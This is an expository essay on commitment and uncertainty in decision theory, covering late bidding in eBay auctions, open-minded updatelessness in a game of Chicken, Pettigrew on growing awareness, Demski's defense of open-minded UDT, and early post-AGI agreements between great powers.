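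Existing results show that agents would each choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement under certain conditions, but they assume that all agents commit independently and can verify how the others would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work that suggests the first assumption is unnecessary. Rivals may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original problem. Even finding out whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can take a great deal of computation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that the question is NP-hard in some settings. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a first brief report on whether AI models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and says that a lack of staff is holding the work back.

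### Bidding late

Committing early helps when the rival has time to respond, but in an auction a bidder can gain by acting too late for the rival to respond. Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, describes a bidder, Jeff, who offered up to $2,100 for an amplifier on eBay. Five minutes before the end, another bidder pushed the price to $2,150. By the time Jeff had thought hard and realised that he would have paid $2,500, the auction was over.

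On eBay, a bidder enters a ceiling and the site bids for them, raising the price only as far as it has to. If all bidders know what the item is worth to them, it doesn't matter when they enter that amount. Rasmusen studies two bidders, only one of whom knows his own value. The other can work his out, but this takes time and effort. He first enters a low ceiling and works out his value only if the price reaches it, because until then he is unlikely to overpay by much.

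Suppose the uninformed bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and he will think about it if the price reaches 20 early enough. If he never thinks about it, he eventually bids the average, 50. The table shows what the informed bidder can expect to gain.

| Item's value to the informed bidder | Bid early, so that the rival thinks | Bid at the last moment |
|---|---|---|
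| 40 | 6 | 0 |
| 60 | 16 | 10 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 38.5 | 40 |

An informed bidder who values the item at less than 80 should bid early, because the rival may then discover that he doesn't want it much and drop out. If she values it above 80, she would make a large profit at a price of 50, so she waits rather than risk the rival discovering that he wants it more than he thought. In Rasmusen's equilibrium, she still places a small early bid, because placing none would reveal her high value.

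The informed bidder learns nothing by waiting. She gains only because her rival needs time and effort to work out his valuation. He can protect himself by doing this before the auction starts, which is worthwhile if it takes little effort. The auctioneer can protect him by extending the auction after each late bid, as Amazon's auctions did. Like the Boomerang protocol, this gives the other side time to respond.

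Bidders did behave differently under the two rules. Rasmusen cites a comparison by the economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels, in which 9% of eBay bidders for computers and 16% of those for antiques bid in the last five minutes, compared with 1% on Amazon. On eBay, experienced bidders bid later than inexperienced ones, while on Amazon they bid earlier. In a survey of about 70 late bidders, most said they waited to keep the price down, and 88% said they had known from the start roughly what the item was worth to them.

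All of this fits Rasmusen's model, in which the late bidder is the informed one, but it also fits other explanations he lists. Bidding late avoids a bidding war with people who raise their offer whenever someone outbids them, and it hides an expert's opinion of an antique from less knowledgeable rivals. Jeff Ely and Tanjim Hossain tested the tactic by bidding on newly released DVDs. Late bids paid better, but Ely and Hossain attributed this to naive bidders and to the many simultaneous auctions for the same film.

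## A commitment made before a possibility was known

Alice is playing Chicken against someone who moves first and can predict her perfectly. She has committed to driving straight whatever he does, and expects him to foresee this and swerve. Instead, he drives straight at her. It occurs to her only now that he may be a driver who never swerves.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin use this game in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) to study agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of everything that matters. Commitment races make this more likely because they push agents to commit early, when they have had less time to think.

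### Uncertain or unaware

An agent is uncertain about a hypothesis if it has considered the hypothesis and given it a probability. An agent that has never thought of a hypothesis is unaware of it and gives it no probability, not even zero. For example, someone can play half a board game without suspecting that a certain rule exists, and her awareness grows when she discovers the rule.

At first, Alice was aware only of what Macé and colleagues call a normal predictor, who does whatever is best for him given her policy. She was unaware of the "crazy" type, who drives straight on regardless, perhaps by mistake. The table gives her payoffs.

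| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight | 0 (he swerves) | −10 (they crash) |
| Swerve if he drives straight | −1 (he drives straight) | −1 |

She commits to driving straight because she has only the first column in mind. If she had known about both types and assigned probability p to the crazy one, driving straight would have been worth −10p and swerving −1, so she should have planned to swerve if p was above 0.1.

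Suppose Alice could have spent a day thinking before she committed. An observer who considers the two types equally likely values driving straight at −5 and swerving at −1, so he thinks Alice would gain 4 by discovering in time that her opponent might be the crazy type. But Alice would value the day at zero, because she is sure her opponent will give way.

Alice can't correct this with a better calculation. The value of information and the value of computation are both averages over possible results, and to include "I realise that he may never swerve" among those results, she would need to have realised it already. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* makes this point about plans for revising beliefs. People can list the evidence they may get tomorrow, but listing an idea requires already having it. Pettigrew concludes that an agent can't calculate the expected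 utility of a plan for responding to new ideas, because the states in its model don't specify which ideas it will have.

Alice could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", much as the person planning her evening estimated from experience how good her next idea would be. But Alice also needs to know how driving straight would turn out in that case. Suppose she gives the unknown case a probability of 0.2 and assumes that swerving would still be worth −1. If driving straight would then be worth −10, the overall value of driving straight is −2 and she should plan to swerve. If it would be worth −2, the overall value is −0.4 and she should plan to drive straight. She has little basis for choosing between these figures. Even a good estimate wouldn't settle what she should do once she has thought of the crazy type specifically.

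### Three ways to treat the old commitment

Macé and colleagues compare three rules for an agent that makes updateless choices and then becomes aware of something new.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its policy. This is consistent over time but sometimes impossible, for example if the newly discovered rule of the board game forbids the planned move.

An open-minded agent first replaces its prior (the probabilities it started with) with the one it now thinks it should have had at the outset, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. The first step differs from ordinary updating, which can only redistribute probability among hypotheses the agent has already considered.

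The third rule, unexploitable open-mindedness, is to do the same unless others could take advantage of the revision, in which case the agent keeps the old policy.

The next table shows what Alice does under each rule when she sees her opponent drive straight, and the policy's expected utility under the revised prior. The first row adds an agent that takes his move as given.

| Rule | Crazy type has prior probability 0.5 | Crazy type has prior probability 0.05 |
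|---|---|---|
| Take his move as given | Swerve (−1) | Swerve (−1) |
| Closed-minded | Drive straight (−5) | Drive straight (−0.5) |
| Open-minded | Swerve (−1) | Drive straight (−0.5) |
| Unexploitable open-minded | Drive straight (−5) | Drive straight (−0.5) |

The right-hand column shows how much of the early commitment the open-minded rule preserves. A normal predictor would have foreseen that Alice wouldn't swerve, so when her opponent drives straight at her, she can be certain that he is crazy. She still drives on and crashes, because that policy was best before she knew whom she faced. An open-minded agent changes its policy when it learns of new possibilities, but not when it learns which possibility is real. Like an agent that pays Omega after the coin has landed tails, it accepts a certain loss for the sake of a case it knows didn't occur.

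### Exploiting an open mind

In the left-hand column, a normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. He foresees that if he drives straight, she will think of the crazy type and swerve. So he drives straight, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best from its revised prior.

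They prefer the open-minded rule, even though others can exploit it, because refusing to be exploited does more harm than good here. At even odds, a closed-minded Alice gets 1 more than an open-minded one against normal predictors and 9 less against crazy ones, which is 4 less on average.

A critic could reply that this restarts the race in another form. If rivals know that Alice is open-minded, they can do something outlandish that she has never considered and wait for her to revise her prior and give in. But she gives in only where she would have planned to if she had known of the possibility from the start, so she does no worse than an agent that was fully aware all along. This defence holds as long as her rivals can't influence how much probability she gives to a new idea. If she divides her prior equally among all the types she can think of, a rival can get her to give any strange type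 a probability of one half just by bringing it to her attention. If she instead asks how often such types would arise, for instance by considering what kind of evolution could produce them, she may give the type a probability of 0.05 and drive straight on.

An open-minded agent may also want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: open-mindedness takes too much computation, the agent distrusts the beliefs or preferences it may acquire later, or others treat closed-minded agents better. Others might treat them better because a fixed policy is easier to predict and is therefore a more effective commitment.

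### How much weight a new possibility deserves

Whether an open-minded Alice swerves depends only on whether her revised prior for the crazy type is above 0.1. Macé and colleagues leave that prior to a separate theory, and Pettigrew's results suggest that there may be no single right value for it.

The standard Bayesian response to new evidence is to condition on it, ruling out the possibilities it contradicts and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. A natural counterpart for new ideas, called reverse Bayesianism, is to give the new possibility some probability and keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. This doesn't help Alice, because it leaves open how much probability the new possibility should get. Pettigrew also rejects it as a general rule. Suppose someone knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics and gives a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist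 and conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. She may reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of one quarter. That makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative", although the two were equally probable before.

Pettigrew then takes six arguments for conditioning on evidence and applies them to new awareness. They all support the same rule for evidence, but they come apart here:

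- Two of them place no constraint on the new beliefs.
- Two require the agent's present credence in a claim to be a weighted average of the credences that it might adopt later. Pettigrew considers this nearly toothless, since an agent may revise its beliefs in a bizarre way after one discovery if it would revise them in an equally bizarre and opposite way after another.
- Two require the agent to keep its old credences if the discovery only splits a known possibility into finer ones, as with the liberals. If the discovery is a wholly new possibility, they require nothing.

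Alice's discovery is of the last kind. The requirement about averages doesn't help her either. If she was certain that her opponent was normal, her credence of 1 can be an average of her later credences only if they are all 1. Taken literally, then, she could never doubt him under this requirement.

A weaker argument about bets does give her some guidance. If she stays certain that he is normal, she will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if he is. Now that she is aware of the crazy type, she can see that the ticket might lose her money and can't make her any. She should therefore give the crazy type some probability above zero, but the argument doesn't settle whether it should be 1% or 90%.

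Pettigrew thinks a person is bound by a prior only while she sees the world through it. A discovery can end this, typically because she realises she would have started with different beliefs had she known of the new possibility. She may then adopt a new prior, perhaps by working out what she would have believed at the outset with that knowledge. The open-minded rule begins with this same step, but Pettigrew permits it without requiring it. He exempts philosophers who hold that any body of evidence justifies exactly one set of credences, since for them the old prior never mattered.

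If Pettigrew is right, two agents can follow the open-minded rule correctly and do opposite things, one swerving with a prior of 0.5 and the other crashing with a prior of 0.05. So the rule specifies how an agent should use its revised prior but gives little help in choosing one. Macé and colleagues like the idea of an agent choosing in advance a general method for setting priors, but they also want the agent to be able to revise the method if it discovers a better one.

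### Not knowing which prior to trust

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), also titled *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, applies the idea more widely. When Omega returns every week to collect $100 on the same coin toss, the agent doesn't discover any new possibility, since it always knew that the coin could land either way. An agent that revised its prior only when its awareness grew would therefore keep paying. Demski's reason for eventually stopping is that people don't know exactly which prior they ought to use.

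Demski explains this with an imagined conversation in which engineers want to build an updateless AI that acts on humanity's prior. They have narrowed the prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. If the AI acted on an even mixture of the two, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The engineers would therefore want the AI to find out which prior is right and then use it. Demski argues that people are in the same position with their own priors, so they shouldn't be completely updateless either.

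A participant in the discussion objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already learn in such cases. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another loses the agent $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The policy "do the calculation, then open the right envelope" is best from the start, so the agent doesn't need to revise its prior.

Demski replied with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. Both hypotheses are equally likely, and the agent will find out which is true before it acts. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are valuable, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are. Choosing the one that isn't valuable is worth nothing.

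| Policy | Each hypothesis values only what happens if it is true | Each hypothesis also values what happens if the other is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless agent learns and acts on what it learns, as in the envelope example. In the right-hand column, it makes rainbows even after finding out that only puppies matter. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. The objector wasn't sure they made sense. Demski answered that a prior broad enough to learn from contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning.

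Others questioned the example of the lizards, who reward agents for updating. One participant pointed out that an ordinary agent can also have a strange prior, such as a belief that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because evidence can lower an ordinary agent's credence in such a god, whereas an updateless agent keeps acting on the probability it first gave the lizards. Another participant suggested that worlds that punish updating might balance those that reward it. Demski conceded overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. A third proposed that an agent with limited computing power should spend it on more probable worlds and ignore the lizards, in which case the limit would protect the agent from a mistake that an unlimited one might make.

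Several participants would keep paying Omega. Over 50 years of weekly visits, an agent would pay $260,000 if the coin landed tails, but it would have received $26 million if the coin had landed heads.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which the heads and tails branches bargain with each other. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent has $500, and the bargain maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. The product is highest if the agent pays twice and then stops, which leaves $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails. But this result assumes that each branch would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each would keep its $500, the tails branch could only lose by paying and would never agree to it. Demski acknowledges that the tails branch has no motive to bargain over a single game, and calls the idea hand-wavy.

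The discussion didn't produce a general rule, and one participant argued that there can't be one, much as the reply about policy selection did. Demski hopes to get some of the benefits of both early commitment and learning by accepting Omega's offer only some of the time.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Waiting to learn more has a further drawback if two sides can make a deal only while both are uncertain. A homeowner can insure a house against lightning before it is struck, but not afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to agreements made before the economy is transformed by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

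In its main example, two great powers are competing for future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each values resources by their logarithm to base 10, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, competing has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore much prefer an agreement that gave them 5,000 each. After each side has received the 100 units that it needs to be no worse off, 9,800 units remain as the gain from the agreement. If one side wins with probability p, the gain is

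S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Gain from an agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 80% | 8,409 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 99% | 879 |

Waiting reduces this gain on average even if one side is already ahead. Suppose the stronger side's chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year. The gain will then be 9,353 or 6,016, for an average of 7,685, which is 724 less than today. Spreading out the probability always lowers the average of S(p) because its curve bends downwards everywhere, unlike Ramsey's curve for the value of evidence.

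The stronger side may still want to hold out, because its prospects without a deal improve on average as it learns more. But the weaker side can make an early agreement worthwhile for both by offering the stronger side a larger share of today's gain.

This argument assumes that the two sides agree on the odds and have thought of every outcome that matters. If a third power might win, or if resources turn out to have uses that nobody has imagined, the formula leaves out part of what they could learn by waiting. Forethought's main worry about early agreements is similarly that people may regret their reasoning as well as their luck, for example if they sign away resources because they couldn't imagine what to do with them.

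One remedy is a clause that voids the agreement if a trusted judge later finds that signing was a mistake, given what the parties could have known at the time. Like an open-minded agent, the judge would reassess the original choice without considering how things turned out. Such a mistake may be hard to tell from ordinary regret, and whoever is losing has a reason to claim that a mistake was made.

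Another remedy is to agree for a limited period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But if one side is much stronger when they renegotiate, it can demand better terms, so the two sides lose part of the benefit of agreeing early. They may also race to strengthen their positions before the agreement expires.

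Forethought also considers capping how much anyone can commit. If nobody may stake more than 10% of their claim to future resources, someone whose agreement overlooks something important can lose at most that 10%, and no judge has to decide what they should have foreseen.
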